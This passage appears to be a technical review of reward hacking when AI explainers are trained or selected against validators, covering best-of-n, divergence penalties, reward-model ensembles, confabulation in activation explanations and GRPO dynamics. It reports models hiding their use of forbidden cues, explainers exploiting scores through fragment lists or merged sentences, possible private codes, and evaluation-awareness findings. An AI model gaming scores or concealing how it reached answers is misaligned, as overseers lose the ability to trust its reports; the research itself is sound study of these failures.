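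Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the candidates at random but favours high scores, adds a second setting to adjust, the temperature. When Khalaf and colleagues made a reward model wrong about only its top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. With the weak model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this decline. Their analysis favours ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is accurate. It also gives a regret bound that doesn't grow with n but depends on the validator's largest error instead of its average error.

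*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of selection for each prompt. It selects aggressively when few candidates score near the maximum, because a rare high scorer may really be better, and more cautiously when many do. Hsu and colleagues call the case with many high scorers heavy-tailed, which differs from how Kwa and colleagues use the term.

On mathematics and chat tasks with up to 1,024 samples, true reward under ordinary best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while a consistently cautious rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule avoided the fall and reached higher true reward than the cautious one. However, it relies on an estimate of the crowding from the top few scores. Hsu and colleagues warn that this estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and Choi and colleagues used 25 per neuron for their database.

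### Penalties for moving away from the original

The usual protection in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty with weight β. Its effect on the one-in-a-million exploit is easy to calculate if every other explanation has the same score and the exploit scores 0.5 higher. At the optimum of the penalized objective, the odds of the exploit are 10⁻⁶ · e^(0.5/β):

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | How often the optimal explainer writes the exploit |
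|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 95% |

A small change in β can make the exploit dominant instead of negligible. GRPO makes β harder to set because the effective β varies between inputs. For L31/N8883, the effective β is 0.013, and at that value the optimal explainer would write the exploit almost every time. An actual training run may stop long before reaching that optimum.

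Experiments with chat reward models provide limited evidence that KL penalties help. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and the score has no upper limit, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so a KL constraint can fail completely. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability e^(−√t). A policy that increases this probability to 1/t raises the average score by about 1. This requires a KL divergence of 0.04 for t = 100, 0.009 for t = 10,000 and 0.001 for t = 1,000,000, so the same gain takes less divergence when it comes from more extreme errors. With normally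 distributed errors, raising the average by one standard deviation always requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

Other penalties are more sensitive to large changes in the probability of a single text. Huang, Block and colleagues use the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. In the example above, a χ² penalty would make the exploit 1 + 0.5/β times as likely, while a KL penalty allows up to e^(0.5/β) times. At β = 0.03, the exploit would appear in about one in 57,000 explanations with the χ² penalty and in 95% with the KL penalty.

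They apply this penalty when choosing among samples, without any training, and prove that their guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On grade-school mathematics problems, their method stayed accurate at large n, while best-of-n became less accurate. But the penalty falls equally on exploits and on rare but excellent explanations, which is why the cautious rule in the experiments by Hsu and colleagues stopped improving early.

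In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of π(z|x)/π₀(z|x) over the new explainer's outputs. Best-of-25 and the explainer that writes the exploit 20% of the time both have a KL divergence of 2.26, but their order-2 Rényi divergences are 2.5 and 10.6 respectively.

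Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. They show that best-of-n is also fairly safe in this respect. If the probability of a score above t falls like e^(−t^θ), the winner's average score grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). These guarantees limit how far the score can inflate, but they don't ensure quality. In their experiments, penalties based on Rényi divergence kept the optimized reward closer to the gold reward than KL penalties did. However, for part of this work they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, because common chat reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

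### Using several validators

Exploiting the errors of several validators at once should be harder than exploiting those of one. Averaging the scores of k validators with independent errors divides the error variance by k. In the normal model with equal variances and n = 25, averaging five validators would raise the gain in quality from 1.39 to 1.79. If half of the error variance were common to all five, the gain would be only 1.55, and adding more validators couldn't remove the shared half.

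An explainer can also exploit an average of several validators through one faulty member. If one validator gives a worthless explanation 1 and the other four give it 0.1, the average is 0.28, which may still be higher than the scores of honest explanations of a difficult neuron. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the average with two more conservative rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a multiple of the variance between validators from the average. Each ensemble had five small chat reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a much larger reward model measured quality.

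With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, neither conservative rule led to overoptimization. The plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, as might happen when human raters often disagree. All three rules still outperformed a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and its final performance was worse.

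Reward models that share training data tend to share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Self-CTRL shows that the same problem can affect explanations. Its judges were copies of one model, and all eight accepted the irrelevant rule about credit cards, so taking the lowest of their scores would not have caught the mistake. Validators that work in different ways, such as a simulator and a test that edits the input, are less likely to make the same mistake.

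## What happened to accuracy and readability in trained explainers

Several teams have measured whether explanations stay accurate and readable as training raises their scores. The results depend partly on how false text affects the score. If misleading explanations score higher than honest ones, training pushes the explainer towards misleading ones. If the score doesn't depend on whether a detail is true, false details can survive or spread as long as they don't lower it. Other faults come from the warm-start examples, and training on the score doesn't remove them.

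### Reward models that favour concealment

The clearest case of exploitation comes from models that explain their own answers. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice algebra problems and a "math book" containing the worked solutions, which they told it not to use. In a second task, the model chose between a male and a female pronoun in a sentence about someone with a named profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. In both tasks, it wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

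To see whether the model used the forbidden cue, the researchers asked each question again with an unrelated solution in the book, or with "person" in place of the profession. If the answer changed, the cue had probably influenced it. Even before any optimization, having the solution raised accuracy by 18 points, while the share of explanations that mentioned its use rose by less than 2 points.

The reward models in this experiment receive only the prompt and the response, so they can't detect how the model reached its answer. They score correct answers higher than wrong ones, but give a correct answer a lower score if the response mentions using the solution. The model can therefore score highest by using the solution without mentioning it.

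Ferreira and colleagues optimized against two such reward models, with best-of-n and with DPO. For DPO, they drew ten responses to each question and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They called an explanation unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue and the model gave the correct (or stereotypical) answer only when the cue was present. The table shows how often this happened, both for the model's single most likely response and for the majority answer among 16 samples.

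| Training | Algebra, single response | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single response | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| DPO, 8B reward model with disclaimer | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| DPO, 27B reward model with disclaimer | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

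Ordinary DPO made unfaithful explanations more common in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were the pronoun results with the smaller reward model, so the effect depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly.

The evidence from best-of-n is mixed. With 16 samples and the larger reward model, accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy without the solution also rose, from about 56% to about 79%, so the advantage of having the solution shrank a little. On the pronoun task, the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7 points.

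Ferreira and colleagues also report that unfaithful explanations became steadily more common as n grew. But their count compares the winning response with a single random response to the altered question. Selection makes only the winner more accurate, so some of the increase would appear even if the model never used the cue.

Causal attribution gives the reward model some of the missing information. Before a response is scored, this method checks whether its correct or stereotypical answer disappears when the cue is removed. If so, it adds a disclaimer to the response saying that the model used the cue. With best-of-16 and the larger reward model, this closed 41% of the gap between having and not having the cue on algebra, and 71% on pronouns. A simpler rule, which adds the disclaimer after any change in the answer, closed only 9% and 32%. That rule doesn't require knowing the correct answers,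 but it also flags many changes where the cue didn't help.

With DPO, the stricter rule made unfaithful explanations less common than ordinary DPO did in all eight comparisons, but the majority results on algebra were still worse than before training. The disclaimer goes on every response that appears to depend on the cue, including those that already admit using it. The method therefore discourages using the cue more directly than it encourages honesty about it. Researchers also have to know in advance which cue to remove.

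### False claims under reconstruction training

The reconstruction score for a natural language autoencoder doesn't favour concealment, since it only compares two vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked the accuracy of their explanations during training by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims it could check against the passage. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat. Removing true claims hurts reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the researchers thought that further training might reduce false claims, but it didn't. The writing quality of the explanations declined steadily during training.

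In smaller open models, false claims became more common during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated Anthropic's recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. One judge compared each claim with the passage. Another saw only the explanation and counted writing faults such as contradictions, repetition and unfinished sentences. The share of claims the passage didn't support rose by up to 11 percentage points after the warm start, and writing faults increased by 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation.

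One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

The explanations became more useful during training, even though they also made more false statements about each passage. Lek and colleagues paired similar passages that give different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They then had a language model answer the question from the explanation alone. Without an explanation, it could only guess. The typical probability it gave to the right answer, converted from their log scores, rose from 0.60–0.67 after the warm start to 0.68–0.82 late in training, depending on the explained model.

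The team that trained an explainer for Qwen2.5-7B on false summaries saw a larger drop in accuracy in its ordinary run. Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new passages into claims and rated how well each fitted the passage, giving generous partial credit. The team calls a fitting claim plausible rather than true because nobody knows what the model was computing. Plausibility fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning.

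The run that began with false summaries ended with almost the same FVE, but plausibility rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that reconstruction doesn't select against false claims, but notes that the team did not address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility.

The Qwen2.5-7B run used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own run on that model, which may have hurt its results. Explainers also seem to be more accurate for larger models. In Anthropic's explainer for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were plausible, although its FVE was only 0.61. When Lek and colleagues tested the explainers that Anthropic released for open models, 93% of claims were unsupported for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

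The measured share of false claims depends heavily on the judge. For the released Qwen2.5-7B explainer, Dingeto counted 75% of claims as false, while Lek and colleagues counted 93% because they included claims that the passage neither supports nor contradicts. Trends within one study are therefore more informative than differences between studies. Anthropic's rate stayed flat while rates elsewhere rose, which could reflect differences in model size, amount of training or choice of judge. None of these studies applied the same judge to training runs for both Claude and open models.

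### What paraphrasing and shuffling test

When writing quality falls, one worry is that the explainer has begun to use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several rewrites, each of which disrupts a different way the text could carry such a code. Shuffling the bullet points removes anything stored in their order, paraphrasing removes anything that depends on exact word choice, and translation into French removes most of the original spelling.

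All three rewrites reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. The reconstructor therefore relies mainly on content that rewording preserves, whether or not that content is true.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One made the explanation coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because both rewrites remove information. But the loss from the first rewrite suggests that contradictory claims help the reconstructor, which would be bad for readability. For example, the three wrong names for Di'Jonn Grizzell, "Ellis", "Gellell" and "Ellzell", each share some letters with "Grizzell", so together they may narrow down the name better than any one would. Reconstruction training may therefore favour keeping all three, even though an editor would keep one at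 most.

The logarithm in Anthropic's reward may also have contributed to the decline, since explanations were better written without it.

### Why false details can leave the score high

A mostly false explanation may reconstruct an activation well because it quotes the end of the passage correctly, or because its false claims form a code. The write-up of the Qwen2.5-7B runs cites earlier work that supports the first reason. In that work, removing an explanation's final paragraph, which describes the last token, ruined reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affected it.

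Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims made by the released Qwen2.5-7B explainer with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing also largely preserved the score, but masking the content words made it collapse, so the explainer seems to convey the general topic more than particular facts. The 2% is probably an underestimate, since a similar test had only a 28% detection rate for a topic known to be in the activation.

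The experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B seems to show the opposite, since replacing the names, numbers and quotations lowered FVE three times as much as rewriting topics and style. The difference was even larger for Anthropic's released explainers, where the two changes lowered FVE by 0.394 and 0.103. In one sample, changing details such as "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" to "Austin" lowered it by 0.89, whereas keeping those details and presenting the text as accounting instead of mapping lowered it by only 0.003.

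The two results may be compatible. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the other experiment changed all the specifics at once, including quotations. If those quotations included the last words of the passage, the swap replaced the part that reconstruction depends on most. Swapping names and numbers but leaving the quoted ending alone would show how much the false details contribute.

Many details may be missing from the activation. Probes that Dingeto trained on the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. If so, an explainer that names a person or a place in every explanation will often have to guess.

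### Habits from the warm start

The explainer probably learned to make specific statements partly from its first training examples, which were summaries written by Claude. Anthropic invited Claude to include specific examples from the text and required it to describe the end of the passage. The trained explainers kept even the bold headings of these warm-start summaries. Claude could read the passage and quote it accurately, but the explainer learned the same specific style with only a vector to work from.

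Reinforcement learning does remove some habits. In a variation on the experiment with the sentence about destroying Carthage, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in its summaries, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. Like the fixed sentence, these metaphors took up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements about the passage needn't take more space than true ones, and the reconstructor had already learned from false summaries, which may be why false statements persisted.

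The warm start may also explain why the explanations sound like reports of thoughts. Claude's instructions are to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, partly to limit guesses about an assistant's inner life.

Claims about a model's thoughts are much harder to check than claims about a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the claim that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. They counted a transcript as showing this suspicion if any of 50 explanations from it did. By this measure, the suspicion appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and adding a vector associated with being tested raised it. Šekrst and Geld object that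 a vector encoding artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. In their view, the tests show that something in the activation distinguishes evaluations from real use, but not that it is a belief.

Comparing explanations with the passage can also count a useful claim as false. For example, the mentions of Russian that led Anthropic's team to faulty training data had no support in the prompt. Lek and colleagues partly avoided this problem by excluding claims about hidden computation and future text from their count.

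### Adding a reward for true statements

If the reconstruction reward doesn't measure truth, an obvious remedy is to reward truth as well. In the experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, ordinary reconstruction training had raised FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but language-model judges preferred the new explanations only 54.5% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The researcher then added a fact-checking term to the reward, equal to the share of the explanation's names, numbers and similar specifics that appear in the passage. An explanation that mentions "Jake" and "17" scores 0.5 on this term if only "Jake" appears in the passage.

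This reward raised the share from 12% to 42% without lowering FVE. The judges preferred the model trained with it 83.6% of the time. Their preference is useful evidence because they were not part of the reward.

The fact-checking term checks only for exact matches, so an explainer could exploit it by mentioning a single safe name and avoiding all other specifics, or by copying a name from the passage and making a false claim about that person. "Jake sold the farm" would pass even if Jake had bought it. The term would also reject "seventeen" when the passage has "17". The rise to 42% therefore shows that more of the names and numbers came from the passage, but not that the statements about them were true.

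Bazzani and Mossing used a language model, which can judge whole statements, to penalize false claims throughout training, but the explanations became vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary explainer invented a student organization at Berkeley and a club at Loyola Chicago. The explainer trained with the extra penalty described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. This description is more accurate but less informative.

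They got better results by adding the judge only for a final 50 iterations, after 500 of ordinary training. Claude Opus 4.8 rated each explanation s from 1 to 9 against the passage and four possible continuations, and the method added

0.0213 · (s − 5)/4

to the reconstruction reward. With this weight, the judge accounted for about half of the variance in the reward. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially, and most other tests showed no meaningful decline, though the explanations became worse at revealing concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, which may have helped. Because the same model supplied the reward and graded accuracy afterwards, a different judge might find a smaller improvement.

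Dingeto tried to reward explanations whose claims matter to the reconstruction. Rejection sampling, which trains on selected samples, and GRPO both raised this reward, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. Training had exploited the score, as it did with the reward models that favoured concealment. The explainer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units being scored without making the reconstruction depend on more of the claims.

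### A richer reconstruction score

Lek and colleagues reduced false claims without checking them against the passage. They changed the reconstruction score, because the usual one fails to reward some useful information. If all activations have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach for an explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that lead to z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the other two still average to zero. The error is therefore 2, the same as with no explanation at all.

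In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation and predicts the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" makes it clear which was the original. The explainer's reward is

R(h,z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the prediction and λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the example with four directions, "horizontal" raises the average reward by about log 2, or 0.69.

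The table compares this method with the ordinary score on the same three models. The last column shows how often a language model answered questions about the passage correctly from the explanation.

| Explained model | Reconstruction score | Unsupported claims | Writing faults per explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
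| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims and writing faults on all three models, with about the same number of correct answers. On two of the models, it was slightly worse at showing whether the explained model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of its claims were still unsupported, and writing faults still increased during training, though more slowly.

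It is unclear why the new score reduces false claims, since it doesn't check them either. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent versions of the reconstructor, while the ordinary method uses the current version. The scorer therefore changes more slowly, which could make it harder for the two models to develop private meanings for words. Using the running average with the ordinary score would show how much of the improvement comes from the averaging.

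## Stability and loss of variety

Best-of-n sampling does not train the explainer, so a bad choice for one neuron does not affect the description of the next. In expert iteration and policy-gradient training, it can, because each update changes the explainer that writes the next batch of candidates. Training can fail outright or gradually narrow the range of explanations the explainer writes.

### How expert iteration narrows the range

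Suppose that half of an explainer's descriptions of a neuron name a topic and half describe a spelling pattern, and that the spelling descriptions always score 0.01 higher, a difference too small to matter to a reader. Best-of-5 returns a topic description only if all five candidates name a topic, which happens 1 time in 32. After one round of perfect distillation, 1 in 32 of the explainer's descriptions names a topic. A second round reduces this to about 1 in 34 million, so topic descriptions have practically disappeared.

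Reinforcement learning on the raw scores, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, would settle at 56% spelling descriptions. GRPO largely loses the protection that the KL penalty provides, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in score.

Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, the average of −log π(z|x) over the explainer's own outputs. Entropy is 0 for an explainer that always writes the same text, and log 2, or 0.69, for one that writes two texts equally often. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell quickly when they trained models only on correct solutions to mathematics problems. These models improved faster than GRPO-trained ones for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the GRPO-trained models later overtook them, which the paper attributes to the loss of exploration.

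Expert iteration can also copy early mistakes. If a false detail appears in 10% of the descriptions of every neuron and doesn't affect the score, about 10% of the winning descriptions will contain it. An explainer that memorizes its targets will then repeat the detail every time for about a tenth of the training neurons and never for the others. The average error rate is unchanged, but the next round has no correct candidate to select for the affected neurons.

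Restarting each round from the original model keeps such errors from building up in the weights. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, found restarts crucial for the best results on mathematics problems. But their version of expert iteration adds each round's accepted samples to those from earlier rounds, so a mistake that is accepted once stays in the training set. Nobody seems to have measured how often expert iteration repeats early mistakes in explanations.

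### Noise and sensitive settings

Policy-gradient training estimates each update from a handful of samples, so part of every update is noise. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested a reward that carries no information. The task was a set of counting puzzles, such as finding how many numbers in a range pass a series of filters. In a single GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, with no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, each answer received a random reward of 0 or 1, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. Random rewards favour no particular kind of answer, so the drop probably came from accumulated noise. A validator whose score differences are mostly chance would give an explainer a similar signal.

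How much a KL penalty helps depends on the task. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers to reverse a sequence of tokens and rewarded them only when the whole sequence was right. Removing the KL penalty raised the share of seven-token sequences that GRPO got wrong at the end of training from 14.5% to 66.6%. But Chaudhry's runs with a correct reward improved accuracy by 7 to 12 points without a KL penalty.

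*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports improvements in only 17 of 36 combinations of model, programming benchmark and metric. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained with groups of four samples, got worse on nearly all its combinations of benchmark and metric, with drops of about 30% on two benchmarks. The small groups may have contributed, because they give a noisier baseline. Training is also sensitive to the division by the standard deviation, which Zhu and colleagues had to remove to avoid a collapse.

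### When every candidate gets the same score

GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. Suppose a validator gives 1 to descriptions above a pass mark of 0.9 and 0 to the rest. All five descriptions of L31/N8883 fail, so they all score 0. The advantage, which is a score's difference from the group mean divided by the standard deviation, is then 0/0. Implementations set this to 0, which leaves only the KL penalty in the update. The result would be the same if all five descriptions passed.

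The correlation scores of the same five descriptions give advantages from −0.77 to 1.91. The explainer can therefore learn that listing word fragments is better than guessing a topic, even though none of the descriptions passes.

If each explanation passes independently with probability p, all n in a group receive the same binary score with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 8, this is 43% when p is 0.1 and 92% when p is 0.01, so the hardest neurons would supply the fewest useful groups. GRPO also gives hard cases little weight on average. For an idealized task with one correct answer, Kaddour shows that the average GRPO update points in the same direction as supervised training on that answer, but is √(p/(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 0.1 when the model is correct 1% of the time and 3 when it is correct 90% of the time.

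Useful groups can also become rarer as training succeeds. In Chaudhry's runs on puzzles of mixed difficulty, the share of groups whose rewards were all identical rose from 26–29% at the start to 61–70% at the end. The DAPO method replaces such groups by sampling more prompts, which keeps each batch informative but requires extra samples.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) directly compared binary and graded ("dense") rewards. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine would find passages containing the answer. The table shows how many groups of eight rewrites had differing rewards before training, and how often the trained model's query put an answer in the top three results.

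| Reward | Groups with differences | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval score in steps | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded score plus expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded retrieval score did better than the binary reward but only matched using the original question unchanged. Adding a rubric based on expert judgements barely changed the number of useful groups but raised the result by two points. A graded reward gives GRPO a signal to learn from, but whether the model learns anything useful still depends on what the reward measures.

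Even with graded rewards, more than half of the groups had no differences in reward, perhaps because the rewriter often produced eight nearly identical queries. A graded score can't separate candidates that are the same, so loss of variety can also leave GRPO with less to learn from.

The gap was larger in programming. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on competition problems. The rate of fully correct programs rose from 21.1% to 25.7% when the reward was the share of tests a program passed, but fell to 9.2% when only fully correct programs earned a reward. A lack of signal alone would have left the rate about where it started, so noisy updates probably also contributed to the drop.

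Skipping a group of answers can be better than training on it when every answer is wrong. Xiong and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so a plain policy gradient lowered the probability of every answer in such a group, which they found seriously harmed training. GRPO skips these groups, and they traced most of its advantage over the plain method to that difference.

Correlation scores rarely tie exactly, which creates a different problem because small differences can produce large advantages. If five equally good descriptions score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, their advantages are −1.58, 0, 0, 0 and 1.58. The description that scored highest by chance is reinforced nearly as strongly as the word-fragment description of L31/N8883, which had an advantage of 1.91 because it outscored the others by a wide margin. A team could skip groups whose scores differ by less than the validator's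 noise.

### Why reranking may gain less after training

Best-of-n reranking raises scores less when an explainer's scores vary less, so training can raise the average score but reduce what reranking adds. For example, if training raises the average from 0.30 to 0.50 but cuts the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.05, the trained and untrained explainers' best scores are about equal with 25 samples each. With 50 samples each, the untrained explainer's best score is higher, at 0.64 against 0.61.

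Bagirov and colleagues measured this effect in their programming experiments. They use max@k, the expected highest score among k samples (best-of-n with n = k). On held-out problems from CodeContests, one of their benchmarks, GRPO raised the average score of a single program from 0.317 to 0.397 but lowered max@128 from 0.710 to 0.688. Entropy also fell. Some correct programs that the original model occasionally wrote had become too rare to find in 128 attempts.

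They then trained for max@k itself. For each problem, the method samples n programs, forms every possible set of k from them, and gives program i the reward

r̃ᵢ = (1/C) · Σ (highest score in the set)

The sum runs over the sets that contain program i, and C is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The method then converts these rewards into advantages, as GRPO does.

For the five descriptions of L31/N8883 and k = 4, the best description gets a reward of 0.688 and each of the others gets 0.572. After normalization, the advantages are 2 and −0.5. Under GRPO, the description that scored 0.28 had a slightly positive advantage and the one that scored 0.01 had the lowest. Here both get −0.5, so training does not favor a safe, mediocre description over a wild guess.

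Now suppose that two of the five descriptions score 0.86. Every set of four contains at least one of them, so all five get the same reward and the update stops. Ordinary GRPO would keep making the two good descriptions more common and the other three less common. Training for max@k stops changing the explainer once a few samples are enough to find a good answer, so the explainer can keep producing varied descriptions.

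The full method also corrects for reusing each batch in several updates. The table compares it with GRPO after one pass through the training problems. Scores are the average share of tests passed.

| Training | CodeContests, one sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| GRPO | 0.397 | 0.688 | 0.339 | 0.586 |
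| GRPO, three updates per batch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| max@k, three updates per batch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

With 128 samples, training for max@k scored 0.017 and 0.008 higher than GRPO using the same number of updates, but with one sample it scored 0.031 and 0.005 lower. It therefore suits a team that will always rerank many samples, but not one that will publish the first sample. Training doesn't always reduce variety. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary GRPO with three updates per batch raised the best-of-128 score to 0.627.

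The best available evidence suggests that training an explainer doesn't seriously reduce the variety of its explanations. After one round of distillation, the neuron explainer that Choi and colleagues trained still scored higher than the original with 50 samples each. However, one round may be too little training to cause a serious loss of variety, and their measurements don't cover reinforcement learning.

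Variety also helps to detect confabulations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) studied activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. When asked for a secret word that the other model was avoiding, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 94.3% on the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed. Agreement is a useful check because wrong answers tend to differ. If training made an explainer repeat the same wrong answer, that answer would pass the check.

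### Comparisons on mathematics problems

The direct comparisons between expert iteration and policy gradients come from mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer. They don't test explanations, and their results conflict.

| Comparison | Before | Expert iteration | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, Llama-2 7B, school word problems | 41% | 48% | 46% (best PPO version) |
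| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three benchmarks | 23.6% | 52.3%, or 56.1% with clipping | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Chaudhry, Qwen3-4B-Base, counting puzzles | 67.3% | 66.9% after one round, 70.1% after three | 77.8% (GRPO) |

Havrilla and colleagues drew 96 samples per question in each round of expert iteration. Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds when they began with a fine-tuned model, and it needed about as many samples as PPO. Both methods raised the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 96 attempts, from 72% to 80% for expert iteration and to 77% for PPO with the simplest reward. This is evidence that loss of variety isn't inevitable, although the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which can itself reduce variety. Rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final answer didn't help PPO. Such a reward differs from a correlation,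 which is computed on the finished explanation.

The expert iteration that Xiong and colleagues tested is close to a policy gradient. It samples four answers to each of 1,024 problems, trains on the correct ones, and samples again from the updated model. The version with clipping also uses PPO's correction for reusing a batch. That version came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 points on a smaller Llama model. Iterative DPO scored 48.8% on Qwen, lower than both.

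Chaudhry's expert iteration was further from GRPO. The one-round version drew all its samples from the original model and the three-round version drew new samples twice, while GRPO sampled from the current model at each of 300 steps. Using three rounds closed about 30% of the gap. Chaudhry tuned expert iteration with 27 trial runs and left GRPO at its published settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

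However, the training data may have been a handicap. Chaudhry kept every correct solution, so easy puzzles dominated. On the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 accepted solutions came from hard puzzles, where GRPO gained most. Best-of-n selection for explanations avoids this imbalance by keeping only the highest-scoring explanation for each neuron. Chaudhry also notes that the experiment doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues' results, because it didn't test expert iteration with fresh samples at every step.

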